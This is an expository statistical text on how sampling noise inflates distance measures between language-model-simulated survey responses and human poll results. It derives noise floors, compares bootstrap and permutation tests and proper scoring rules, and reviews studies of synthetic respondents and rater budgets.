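Even a model that reproduced public opinion perfectly would usually have a nonzero distance from a survey's results, because the survey covers only a sample of the population and shares vary slightly from sample to sample. If half of a country supports a policy, two polls of 100 people have only about a 6% chance of finding the same number of supporters. With four equally popular answers, the chance that all four counts match is about 1 in 2,800.

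The share in the first poll is as likely to be above the share in the second as below it, so the difference between them averages zero over many pairs of polls. But a distance can't be negative, so a gap in either direction increases it. As Hung explains, these gaps can't cancel the way signed differences do, so the expected distance is above zero even when the two populations are identical. The expected distance between two finite samples from one population is called the noise floor.

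### Deriving the noise floor

Suppose that n people and m model answers come from the same distribution, with true shares p₁, p₂ and so on. For option i, the gap between the two observed shares averages zero, and its standard deviation is

√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) × √(1/n + 1/m)

In reasonably large samples, the gap follows a bell curve, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is √(2/π) or about 0.80 standard deviations. Total variation distance is half the sum of these absolute gaps, so its noise floor is

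TV ≈ 0.40 × √(1/n + 1/m) × Σᵢ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Wasserstein distance adds up the gaps between cumulative shares, with no halving. If Pₖ is the true share of answers up to boundary k, the floor in scale steps is

W ≈ 0.80 × √(1/n + 1/m) × Σₖ √(Pₖ(1 − Pₖ))

where the sum covers the K − 1 boundaries between K options.

Jensen-Shannon divergence depends on squared gaps. When two distributions are close, it is approximately one eighth of the sum of each squared gap divided by the option's true share. The average squared gap is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by pᵢ leaves (1 − pᵢ)(1/n + 1/m), and the terms 1 − pᵢ add up to K − 1 over all the options. The floor is therefore

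JS ≈ (K − 1)/8 × (1/n + 1/m) nats

Dividing by 0.693 converts this to bits.

Suppose a question has four equally popular answers, and we compare 100 people's answers with 100 model answers. Then 1/n + 1/m is 0.02, and its square root is 0.141. For each answer, the difference between the human and model shares has a standard deviation of 0.433 × 0.141, or 6.1 percentage points, so the average gap is 4.9 points. Half the sum of four such gaps gives an expected total variation distance of 0.10. For Wasserstein distance, the cumulative shares F are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and the square roots of F(1 − F) add up to 1.37, which gives an expected distance of 0.15 steps. The expected Jensen-Shannon divergence is 3/8 × 0.02, which is 0.0075 nats or 0.011 bits.

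The table gives the floors for these and larger samples. "Exact" means the researcher knows the model's probabilities rather than estimating them from sampled answers.

| People | Model answers | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | Jensen-Shannon distance (base 2) | Total variation | Wasserstein (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.011 | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.154 |
| 100 | Exact | 0.005 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.109 |
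| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | Exact | 0.0005 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.034 |

With ten times as many answers in both samples, the divergence produced by sampling alone falls to a tenth, while total variation and Wasserstein distance fall only to about a third. The divergence falls faster because it squares small gaps. Squaring also makes real differences between a model and the public look much smaller, so the faster fall doesn't make the divergence less noisy. Its square root shrinks at the same rate as the other two measures.

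ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 human judgments per item, allows a rough check of the formula. For two groups of 100 people choosing among three options, the formula gives an expected Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.06 with natural logarithms and 0.08 with base 2. Nie and colleagues reported 0.07 between two such groups.

### The smaller sample sets the floor

Because the floors depend on 1/n + 1/m, a large sample on one side can't make up for a small one on the other. Hung gives the example of comparing 500 citizens with 50 elected representatives on a left-right scale from 0 to 10. If both groups had the same views, spread evenly over the eleven positions, the expected Wasserstein distance would be about 0.50 steps. Interviewing every citizen in the country would lower it only to 0.47, because most of the noise comes from the 50 representatives.

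If a researcher reads the model's probabilities directly, the 1/m term disappears and only the human sample adds noise. Comparing such a model with one that was sampled can therefore be unfair. If 1,000 people divide evenly over four answers and the researcher samples a perfect model 20 times, the expected total variation distance is about 0.15. A second model with a true error of 0.10, whose probabilities the researcher reads directly, would score close to 0.10 and look better than the perfect one.

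The formulas are less accurate when there are very few answers. With five model answers and exact human shares of 25% each, the formula for total variation distance gives 0.31, close to the true expected value of 0.32. The formula for Jensen-Shannon divergence gives 0.11 bits, well below the true expected value of 0.16. Each option has a 24% chance of getting none of the five answers, and about three-quarters of the expected divergence comes from options left empty by chance.

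For a weighted survey, n should be the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. Shepard and colleagues report a margin of error of 1.6 points for 5,103 adults, which implies an effective sample size of about 3,750. If the synthetic poll has the same effective size, chance alone would produce a Wasserstein distance of about 0.02 steps and a total variation distance of about 0.01 on the role-model question. The observed distances are 0.31 steps and 0.22, so sampling noise explains very little of the mismatch.

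### Options, consensus and the number of questions

The number of options affects the three measures differently. The next table assumes 100 people, 100 model answers and opinion divided evenly among the options. Wasserstein distance is scaled from 0 to 1.

| Options | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | Total variation | Scaled Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.098 | 0.051 |
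| 11 | 0.036 | 0.178 | 0.047 |

Going from two answer options to eleven multiplies the floor by ten for Jensen-Shannon divergence and by about three for total variation distance. The scaled Wasserstein floor falls slightly, because random differences between neighboring answers require moving probability only a short way along the scale. A questionnaire with many long answer lists therefore makes any model, even a perfect one, look worse on the first two measures, which ignore answer order.

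That advantage holds only for a single scale. Hung cites a result by Fournier and Guillin that the expected error falls in proportion to 1/√n on one continuous scale, but can fall as slowly as n to the power −1/D when comparing D issues at once, if D is more than 2. Halving the error takes four times as many people on one scale and could take 128 times as many for seven issues.

The total variation and Wasserstein floors are lower when most people choose the same option. Suppose there are four options and 100 answers on each side. If 97% of people choose the first option and 1% choose each of the others, the total variation floor is about 0.03, compared with 0.10 when people split evenly, and the Wasserstein floor is about 0.05 steps, compared with 0.15. The Jensen-Shannon floor stays near 0.011 bits because the formula for that floor includes the number of options but not their shares.

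Averaging over more questions reduces the random variation around the noise floor but doesn't lower the floor, so the average settles on the wrong value more precisely. Suppose a perfect model answers 500 independent four-option questions, again with 100 answers on each side. Its average Jensen-Shannon divergence would be about 0.011 bits, with a standard error of only 0.0004. A researcher who compared this average with zero would confidently conclude that the model differs from the public. Lowering the floor requires more people or more model answers per question.

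### When the model really is different

Sampling noise inflates Wasserstein distance less when the real gaps are large. At each boundary of the scale, the observed gap is the true gap plus a random error. If the true gap is zero, an error in either direction increases the distance, on average by 0.80 standard deviations of the error. If the true gap is large, errors in one direction increase the distance and errors in the other reduce it, so they nearly cancel. At a true gap of two standard deviations, the average increase is only about 0.02 standard deviations.

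On the question of whether Trump keeps his promises, the cumulative shares of adults and synthetic respondents differ by 11, 15 and 37 percentage points at the three boundaries. With 100 people and 100 synthetic respondents, the standard deviations of these gaps would be about 4, 7 and 5 points. Every gap is at least twice its standard deviation, so sampling would bias the distance of 0.63 steps upward by only about 0.001. The bias would be larger for the role-model question because the gap at its third boundary is 4.5 points, less than the standard deviation of 7 points. The expected distance for that question would be 0.33 steps instead of 0.31.

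Jensen-Shannon divergence keeps an upward bias of order 1/n even when the distributions are far apart. Doubling the sample size roughly halves this bias, but a larger real gap does not shrink it. The bias arises because the divergence curves upward as the shares move, so an error that increases it has a slightly larger effect than an equal error in the other direction. For the promises question with 100 answers on each side, the true divergence is 0.225 bits and the expected estimate would be about 0.237. The difference of 0.012 bits is about as large as the floor for two identical distributions.

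### Small groups can look harder to simulate

These effects matter most when researchers divide a survey into small groups. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) compared eight models with Pew respondents who shared one, two or three characteristics, such as party, race and religion. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured the floor by splitting each group of respondents at random and comparing the halves. The average total variation distance between halves was 0.079 for groups defined by one characteristic, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. These averages were within 2% of the theoretical values.

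Each half contains only half of the group's respondents, so these figures overstate the noise in a comparison between a model and the whole group, by a factor of about two if the model's shares are exact. Even so, they are too small to explain the models' errors. For example, GPT-4o-mini's average distance from groups with one characteristic was 0.212.

Noise did, however, make unusual combinations, such as Republican atheists, look harder to simulate than typical groups. They had the highest errors, which seemed to confirm earlier claims that models struggle with people who defy stereotypes, but they also had few respondents. Rennard and Xypolopoulos attribute 0.099 of the 0.277 error for Republican atheists to sampling noise. The remaining 0.178 was below the average for typical groups. Among groups with at least 100 respondents, unusual combinations were no harder to simulate. The subtraction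 is only approximate, because noise and real error don't simply add in total variation distance, but the comparison of larger groups doesn't depend on it.

The panels in STAR, the advice test by Taubenfeld and colleagues, are smaller still, with ten annotators each. If people are evenly divided between two actions and a model divides its 20 responses evenly on average, sampling alone produces an expected gap of about 15 percentage points between the panel and the model. The observed gaps are much larger, at close to 50 points, but a 15-point gap on such a scenario would not be evidence of a difference.

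### How often does a sample have the wrong mode?

Suppose the true shares of four answers are 40%, 36%, 12% and 12%. In a sample of n people, the lead of the first answer over the second averages 0.04, with a standard deviation of

√((0.40 + 0.36 − 0.04²) / n)

With 100 people, the standard deviation is 8.7 percentage points, more than twice the lead, so the second answer comes out ahead about 32% of the time, counting half of the ties. With 1,000 people, the standard deviation is 2.8 points and the second answer comes out ahead 7% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would take about 2,600 people, or about 10,000 if the true lead were 2 points instead of 4.

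In about a third of surveys of 100 people, a model that always gives the true most popular answer would fail this question, and one that always gives the second most popular answer would pass. If the model's mode also comes from 100 sampled answers, a perfect model matches the survey's mode only 56% of the time, because sampling error can change either mode. With 1,000 answers in each sample, it matches 86% of the time.

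Unlike the other measures, modal match is rarely affected by sampling noise when one answer has a large lead. If 70% of people choose one answer and 30% another, a sample of 100 almost never has the wrong mode, but the total variation distance between two such samples averages about 0.05.

### More questions or more people per question?

Pollsters usually ask everyone the same questions, so each question has hundreds or thousands of answers. Researchers who pay people to label texts as toxic or safe have to choose between many texts with a few ratings each and fewer texts with many ratings each. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that one to five raters per item is common. It recommends adding items to measure agreement with the majority, and adding raters to measure how well a model matches the full range of opinion.

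This advice comes from simulations. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to seven datasets, including toxic comments, Amazon reviews and hate speech about Brexit. They used it to simulate human ratings and the answers of two imaginary models. Model A draws its answers from the same distribution as the human ratings, while model B's average rating on each item is shifted by a random amount. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of human ratings at which a test at the 5% significance level could tell A from B.

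With a shift of up to 0.1 and average Wasserstein distance as the metric, this took between 4,000 and 50,000 ratings, depending on the dataset. On six of the seven datasets, 100 raters per item gave the best result, while most of the real datasets have between three and six. Doubling the largest shift to 0.2 lowered the number of ratings needed to between 1,000 and 10,000. More raters per item also helped when the metric was the error in the average rating, which measures only the center of the distribution. With 1,000 items, that metric required at least 25 raters per item.

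A third metric is the share of items on which A is closer to people than B. In Homan and colleagues' results at the 0.1 shift, 100 raters per item was again the best choice on six of the seven datasets. These results give little support to their conclusion that this metric works better with more items and fewer raters.

The contrast between metrics is clearer for unordered categories. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used a similar simulation in which model B's distribution is a mixture of the human one and random noise. The table shows the smallest number of ratings that separated the models with 30% noise, and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result with that many ratings. Accuracy here means that the most common answers match, as in modal match.

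| Dataset | Categories | Ratings, accuracy | Raters per item, accuracy | Ratings, total variation | Raters per item, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2 | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensiveness) | 2 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 5 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, job changes | 12 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

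Accuracy separated model A from model B best with one or two raters per item on four of the five datasets, although the mode of such a small sample is unreliable. This is because more raters help both models find the right mode. Model B's noise changes the shares but often leaves the top answer the same, so B catches up with A when each item has many raters. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings of toxic comments, A had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with 2,500 items and one rater each, but only 23% of the time with ten items and 250 raters each.

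The large number of raters per item that the significance test favored for total variation distance leaves very few items. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover eight comments, and with 240, 250 ratings cover a single tweet, which is too little to judge how well a model matches public opinion. The simulation also leaves out the variety of topics in a real benchmark because it draws every item from one fitted distribution. The best number of raters also depends on the statistical tool, since Pandita and colleagues got the narrowest confidence intervals for total variation distance on these datasets with only one to eight raters per item.

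*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also suggests using more items. It found that rating n documents once each gave more stable results than rating n/2 documents twice each. But it compared only one rating per document with two, so it doesn't show what happens with the dozens needed to estimate a distribution.

The earlier simulations also treat every rating as if it came from a different person. But the same people usually rate many items, and someone who finds most jokes offensive affects the results for every joke they rate. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings from three datasets and kept track of who gave them. In the toxicity data, each group of raters had labeled a batch of 20 comments. Resampling whole batches raised the budget for accuracy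 from 500 to 2,500 ratings and the budget for Jensen-Shannon distance from 500 to 1,000.

In DICES, all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations. Jensen-Shannon distance needed 1,000 ratings whether or not the researchers tracked raters across conversations, but tracking raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100. Accuracy needed 5,000 ratings and did best with 40 raters per item, so even modal match doesn't always work best with one rater per item. When the models differed less and the researchers tracked raters, accuracy couldn't separate the models with up to 50,000 ratings, while Jensen-Shannon distance needed 2,500.

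Opinion surveys have the same dependence between questions, because one set of respondents usually answers all of them. If a sample happens to include too many Republicans, its response shares will be off in related ways on every question that divides the parties. The standard error of an average over 500 such questions is therefore larger than it would be if the questions were independent.

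## How can a score be corrected for sampling noise?

The measured distance between a model's answers and a survey's answers reflects both real differences and sampling noise. Researchers can compare this distance with an estimate of the distance that noise alone would produce, or use a score in which random errors cancel on average.

### Why a bootstrap interval keeps the bias

Researchers usually measure uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw new samples, with replacement, from the answers they already have, recalculate the distance each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Lupu and colleagues recommended this for Wasserstein distance. Of the 14 applications to political topics that Hung lists, three used the bootstrap and nine did not account for sampling noise.

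Suppose that half of a country supports a policy, and a model also answers "yes" half of the time. By chance, 55 of 100 sampled people and 45 of 100 model answers are "yes", so the observed distance is 0.10 although the true distance is zero. The bootstrap resamples people from a group with 55% support and model answers from a group with 45%, so the resampled distances include the accidental gap as well as new noise. They average about 0.105, and their 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.24, so an interval above zero does not show that the true distance is above zero.

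With more answer options, the lower end of the interval is almost always above zero, because the distance is zero only when the two samples match on every option. In Hung's simulations with identical populations, the bootstrapped distances also clustered away from zero, more so with 50 observations per group than with 500.

A standard correction doubles the observed distance and subtracts the bootstrap average. In the example this gives 0.095, which corrects very little. If the observed distance had been 0.01, the bootstrap average would have been about 0.057 and the corrected distance −0.037, but a distance can't be negative. The bootstrap can still estimate how much the measured distance would vary from sample to sample, but not how large it would be if there were no real difference.

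### The permutation test

Hung proposes estimating that missing quantity by shuffling the labels "human" and "model". With n human answers and m model answers, the procedure is:

1. Calculate the observed distance.
2. Pool all the answers.
3. Divide the pool at random into one group of n and one of m.
4. Calculate the distance between these two groups.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 500.

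The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the observed one, with 1 added to both counts:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a distance ≥ the observed distance) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If people and the model have the same distribution, every way of dividing the pool is equally likely to be the observed one. The chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is therefore at most 5%. This holds for small samples, samples of unequal size and distributions of any shape.

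In the example, the pool contains 100 "yes" and 100 "no" answers. About 20% of shuffles give a distance of 0.10 or more, so the p-value is about 0.20 and the gap is not evidence of a difference. The shuffled distances average 0.057. Hung subtracts this average from the observed distance to get the excess distance, and sets any negative result to zero. Here the excess is 0.10 − 0.057 = 0.043.

Some data need a different shuffle. If each person answered several related questions, researchers should move all of that person's answers together. In a weighted survey, the raw human answers may differ from the model's even when the weighted shares match, so shuffling the raw answers would test the wrong hypothesis. If a researcher reads the model's probabilities directly, there are no model answers to shuffle, so the researcher can instead draw many samples of n answers from the model's distribution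 and measure how far each sample falls from it.

### How often the test detects a difference

When there is no real difference, the test should give a false alarm about 5% of the time at a 5% threshold. Hung found rates of 4.4% for evenly spread data, 4.8% for skewed data and 5.1% for sparse data with 729 possible combinations of answers.

Hung then simulated groups that really differed, using positions on two continuous scales. The table shows how often the test detected each difference.

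| What differed | Small difference | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location: one group shifted by 0.05, 0.075 or 0.10 of the scale | 25% | 55% | 83% |
| Dispersion: same mean, different spread | 24% | 48% | 99% |
| Polarization: two clusters, further apart in one group | 8% | 19% | 78% |

In the smallest polarization case, the more divided group's standard deviation was only about 10% larger than the other group's, compared with 20% in the smallest dispersion case. The low rates for polarization therefore don't mean that the test is particularly weak there.

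Sparse data made small differences harder to detect. Six attributes with three levels each gave 729 possible combinations, and each group had only 1,000 observations. When every attribute shifted slightly toward the higher levels (30%, 33% and 37% instead of a third each), the test detected the difference 53% of the time, compared with 11% when only one attribute shifted.

Hung also tried two alternatives on data without a real difference. Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed version of optimal transport, gave false alarms 3.4% of the time on continuous data and 7.5% on sparse data. A test based on work by Papp and Sherlock gave false alarms only 0.3% of the time, so it would probably miss many real differences. Hung built that test by extending their method to a case their theory doesn't cover, so the result may not apply to the original method.

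### What the excess distance can't show

Hung states that the excess distance is a biased estimate of the true distance. It subtracts the noise expected when there is no real difference, but noise adds much less to a distance when the real difference is large.

The question about whether Trump keeps his promises shows how large the overcorrection can be. With 100 people and 100 synthetic respondents, sampling adds almost nothing to the true Wasserstein distance of 0.63 steps, but shuffling the same answers would give an average distance of about 0.14. Subtracting that average would leave an excess of about 0.5, which is much further from 0.63 than the uncorrected distance is.

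A high p-value doesn't show that two distributions are equal, because the samples may be too small to reveal the difference. When the possible combinations of answers far outnumber the observations, even two samples from the same population barely overlap. The distances between shuffled samples are then almost as large as any real distance could be, so the test has little power to detect a difference.

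This matters for the first application of the method to language models. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, repeated six published conjoint experiments with five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between profiles that differ in several attributes, such as two immigrants with different skills and countries of origin. Each synthetic respondent had the background of a real one and saw the same profiles. The researchers measured the Wasserstein distance between the full profiles that people and models chose, and counted a model as passing if the p-value was at least 0.05.

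All five models passed on climate migration but failed on global climate agreements, immigration and housing. In a study of women in politics, the small Llama 3.2 model always passed at the default randomness setting but mostly failed at higher and lower ones. In a study of candidates' gender, all five passed at the default setting, but three failed in some cases at other settings. Hung and colleagues warn that a pass isn't evidence of equivalence, because many of the possible profiles had few or no observations, but their rule makes it easier to pass with less data.

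The design may also have made the test easier to pass. Because each synthetic respondent saw the same profiles as a real one, the two sets of choices overlap more than independent samples would. A shuffle that separates these pairs produces larger distances than a perfect model would, so the test misses some real differences. Shuffling the two labels only within each pair would avoid this.

Every model also passed a simpler check, which measured the Hellinger distance between people's and models' choices on each attribute and required the average to be below 0.3. But this threshold is very lenient. Suppose people have no preference between two levels of an attribute, and a model always picks the profile with its favorite level when only one of the two profiles has it. That level would appear in 75% of the model's choices, but the Hellinger distance would be only 0.18. No model passed the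 strictest check, which compared individual choices, and Llama 3.2 did worst on it. A model that often chose at random could show this same pattern, matching people fairly well overall but poorly on individual choices.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to argue that a model matches people. The test requires the difference between them to be smaller than a margin chosen in advance. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this approach to compare eight models with 843 Americans. They measured how much support for affordable housing fell when a proposed project moved from 2 miles away to an eighth of a mile away, and how much larger this drop was for homeowners than for renters.

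The extra drop among owners was 0.285 points on a four-point scale for people and 0.242 for Qwen 2.5 14B. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.058 to 0.139, within the chosen margin of ±0.20. No other model passed this test, and Qwen would have failed with a margin of ±0.10. Equivalence on this one quantity is weak evidence about the rest of Qwen's answers, which were far from the human distributions.

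### Baselines from human samples

Another way to judge a distance is to compare it with a split-half baseline, which is the distance between two random halves of the human respondents, usually measured over many splits. According to Hung, Cummins used 2,000 splits in a 2026 study that compared 85 people with about 85 synthetic respondents on psychological and political scales.

Hung objects that the halves are smaller than the samples in the real comparison. If N people face M model answers, the ratio of the real comparison's noise floor to the split-half floor is

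½ × √(1 + N/M)

The two floors are equal only when M is a third of N. With 85 answers on each side, the ratio is 0.71, so the split-half baseline is about 41% too high and could hide a real difference. If M is less than a third of N, the baseline is too low, which makes false alarms more likely.

Cai and colleagues avoid the mismatch by simulating two human samples, one the size of the real human sample and one the size of the model sample. They divided their data into 18 cells by party, housing tenure and distance from the project. Each cell had 57 to 157 people and, for Qwen, 80 model answers. For each cell, they drew one sample of each size from the human shares, measured the distance between the two, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table gives the averages over all cells.

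| Measure | Qwen and people | Two human samples | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.561 | 0.098 | 0.463 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.249 | 0.009 | 0.239 |
| Wasserstein (steps) | 0.721 | 0.147 | 0.574 |

Qwen's distance exceeded the human baseline in all 18 cells on all three measures, so sampling noise can't explain the mismatch. The excess has the same flaw as Hung's. It subtracts the full noise floor even where the real gaps are large, so the true total variation distance is probably closer to 0.56 than to 0.46.

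For correlations, noise sets a ceiling instead of a floor, because even a perfect prediction can't correlate perfectly with noisy survey results. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 play 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area and answer 22 new questions. They registered the predictions before the survey, so the model couldn't have memorized the results. They then checked whether the model ranked the questions as people did, for example by average answer or by how much two groups disagreed.

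To find the ceiling, they split the 1,161 people who took the survey into random halves and calculated the correlation, r, between the two halves' rankings. A perfect prediction could achieve a higher correlation than r, because both halves are noisy and each contains only half of the people. The best possible correlation with the full survey is approximately √(2r / (1 + r)), shown in the last column below.

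| Questions ranked by | Model and survey | Two halves of the survey | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Variance | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| City and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.72 |

On differences between full-time workers and unemployed people, the model's correlation was 0.57, while a perfect prediction could have reached about 0.84. Comparing 0.57 with the correlation of 0.55 between halves would make the model seem to have reached the limit. The formula is approximate for rank correlations, and Bafna and colleagues added this analysis after registering their study. These correlations also measure only the order of the questions, so a high value doesn't mean that the model's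 answers were distributed like people's.

Sampling noise can also make models look too uniform. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with people's ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. Noise makes the survey averages differ more between societies than the true averages do, so even a perfect model would appear to vary too little. Correcting for this raised the models' variation between societies from 43–49% of the survey's to 47–54%, so noise explained only a small part of the shortfall.

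### Scoring a forecast against individual answers

Researchers can avoid the noise floor by treating the model's probabilities as a forecast and scoring it against each person's answer. A scoring rule is proper if the true distribution gets the best possible average score, so a model can't gain by reporting anything else. Three common rules work as follows, with lower scores being better:

- The log score is −log qᵢ, where qᵢ is the probability the model gave to the person's answer. Its average is the cross-entropy.
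- The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the others.
- The ranked probability score does the same with cumulative probabilities, so it takes account of order.

For example, the synthetic respondents' shares on the promises question were 5%, 48%, 44% and 3%. For a person who answered "not at all well", the log score of this forecast is 5.06 bits, and the Brier score is 0.05² + 0.48² + 0.44² + 0.97² = 1.37. The forecast's cumulative probabilities at the three boundaries are 0.05, 0.53 and 0.97, and the outcome's are all 0, so the ranked probability score is 0.05² + 0.53² + 0.97² = 1.22. For a person who answered "fairly well", the log score is 1.06 bits, the Brier score is 0.47 and the ranked probability score is 0.22.

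Once the forecast is fixed, each possible answer has a fixed score, and the survey average is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the share of people who gave that answer. The shares in a random sample vary but are right on average, so the average score is too. The argument fails if researchers adjust the model using the same people's answers or estimate the forecast from a few of the model's sampled answers. Estimating the forecast this way adds the model's own sampling noise to the Brier and ranked probability scores.

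In the whole population, the average scores are

Brier = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Ranked probability score = Σₖ (Pₖ − Qₖ)² + Σₖ Pₖ(1 − Pₖ)

where p and q are the human and model shares, and P and Q the cumulative shares at each boundary. The first sum in each formula is the model's error. The second measures how divided people are, and no model can reduce it. It is therefore the lowest possible score, shown below for the three Trump questions.

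| Phrase | Brier score | Lowest possible | Ranked probability score | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good role model | 0.699 | 0.635 | 0.565 | 0.525 |
| Keeps his promises | 0.987 | 0.716 | 0.787 | 0.613 |
| Stands up for what he believes in | 0.898 | 0.719 | 0.796 | 0.629 |

These scores are hard to interpret on their own. The synthetic respondents' Brier score of 0.699 on the role-model question is better than a perfect model could get on the promises question. The log score, like cross-entropy, is infinite for the role-model and beliefs questions.

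Comparing two models on the same people is easier, because human disagreement adds the same amount to both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. On a four-option question, a prediction that gives each option 25% always has a Brier score of 0.75. This prediction scores better than the synthetic respondents on promises and beliefs but worse on the role-model question, as it does with Wasserstein distance.

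Proper scores also remove the reward for collapse that accuracy creates, if the researcher uses the model's probabilities. If people split 42%, 10%, 10% and 38% across four answers, a forecast with these shares has a Brier score of 0.66, while one that puts everything on the first answer has 1.16. But if the researcher draws one answer per person and treats it as a forecast with 100% probability, the Brier score is just twice the error rate, so collapse improves the score again.

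### Removing the bias from squared distances

The model's error in the ranked probability score, Σₖ (Pₖ − Qₖ)², is the Cramér distance, although some authors use that name for its square root. It resembles Wasserstein distance but squares the gaps between cumulative shares instead of taking their absolute values. Calculated from samples, it is also too large on average, but here the bias has a simple formula that researchers can subtract:

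Σₖ (Pₖ − Qₖ)² − Σₖ Pₖ(1 − Pₖ)/(n − 1) − Σₖ Qₖ(1 − Qₖ)/(m − 1)

P and Q are now the observed cumulative shares among n people and m model answers. The last term drops out if the model's probabilities are known exactly. The same correction works for the squared differences in the Brier score, using each option's share instead of the cumulative shares.

In the example with 55 and 45 "yes" answers out of 100, the squared gap is 0.010, and subtracting the two corrections of 0.0025 each leaves 0.005. If both samples had contained 50 "yes" answers, the corrected score would have been −0.005. Negative values balance the positive ones, so the score averages zero over many samples when the distributions are equal. Replacing negative values with zero before averaging would bring the bias back. With this correction, the average over many questions approaches the true average squared distance.

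No correction can make estimates of Wasserstein distance, total variation distance or Jensen-Shannon divergence right on average for every pair of distributions. With a fixed number of answers, the expected value of any estimate is a polynomial in the true shares. Squared gaps between shares are polynomials, but the absolute values and logarithms used in these three metrics are not.

Squared distances have no everyday meaning. On the promises question, the Cramér distance is 0.174. Dividing by the three boundaries and taking the square root gives 0.24, a typical error of 24 percentage points in the share of people on one side of a boundary. The Wasserstein distance gives 21 points. Taking the square root reintroduces some bias, so researchers should do it only after averaging over the questions. Squaring also gives more weight to the largest gap. The boundary before "not at all well" accounts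 for 81% of the Cramér distance on this question, but only 59% of the Wasserstein distance.

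## How much does the score depend on which people were surveyed?

The corrections for sampling noise assume that the respondents are a random sample of the population. If a survey attracts an unrepresentative mix of people, or some of them answer carelessly, the share giving each answer is biased. A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't reduce this bias.

For a share p with bias b, the average squared error is

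b² + p(1 − p)/n

Suppose half of the population supports a policy and a survey overstates support by 5 percentage points. With 5,000 respondents, the squared bias is 0.0025 and the sampling variance is only 0.00005. A simple random sample of 98 people would be as accurate. With a million respondents, the equivalent random sample would still be only 100 people. *Missing data as data* also calls this equivalent size an effective sample size, although the term usually accounts only for precision, not bias.

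*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records from 2021. The larger one, a nonprobability survey with a median of 25,000 respondents, had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a designed survey of about 2,700 people.

### Probability panels and opt-in samples

A probability panel starts from a random sample of a list that covers nearly everybody, such as postal addresses. The pollster writes to the sampled households to invite people to join the panel and take surveys online. An opt-in sample consists of people who found the survey themselves, for instance through an advertisement or a website that pays for answers.

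Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, gave the same questionnaire to three US probability panels and three opt-in samples, each with about 5,000 people. They weighted all six the same way and compared the answers with government figures on 28 subjects, including smoking, employment and voting. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Among adults under 30, the averages were 3.6 and 11.2 points.

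Probability panels have biases too. The three panels had response rates between 1.4% and 7%, counting everyone who declined to join, dropped out or skipped the survey as a nonrespondent. All three overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 percentage points, while the opt-in samples came within 3 points of the actual figure.

The table shows how far each panel was from the official distribution for smoking, calculated from the errors Mercer and Lau report for each answer. The four answers run from smoking every day to never having smoked 100 cigarettes. The shares in each row are rescaled to sum to 100%.

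| Sample | Every day (%) | Never (%) | Total variation | Wasserstein (steps) | Jensen-Shannon (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 9 | 65 | | | |
| Probability panel 1 | 8 | 66 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Probability panel 2 | 10 | 62 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Probability panel 3 | 10 | 64 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.000 |
| Opt-in sample 1 | 20 | 54 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.025 |
| Opt-in sample 2 | 19 | 57 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.021 |
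| Opt-in sample 3 | 15 | 59 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.007 |

A simple random sample of 5,000 people would differ from the true shares by an average total variation distance of about 0.008. Chance could therefore explain much of the best probability panel's distance, but very little of the opt-in samples' distances. A model that matched the official shares exactly would be 0.36 steps from the first opt-in sample, which is further than Pew's synthetic respondents were from adults on the role-model question.

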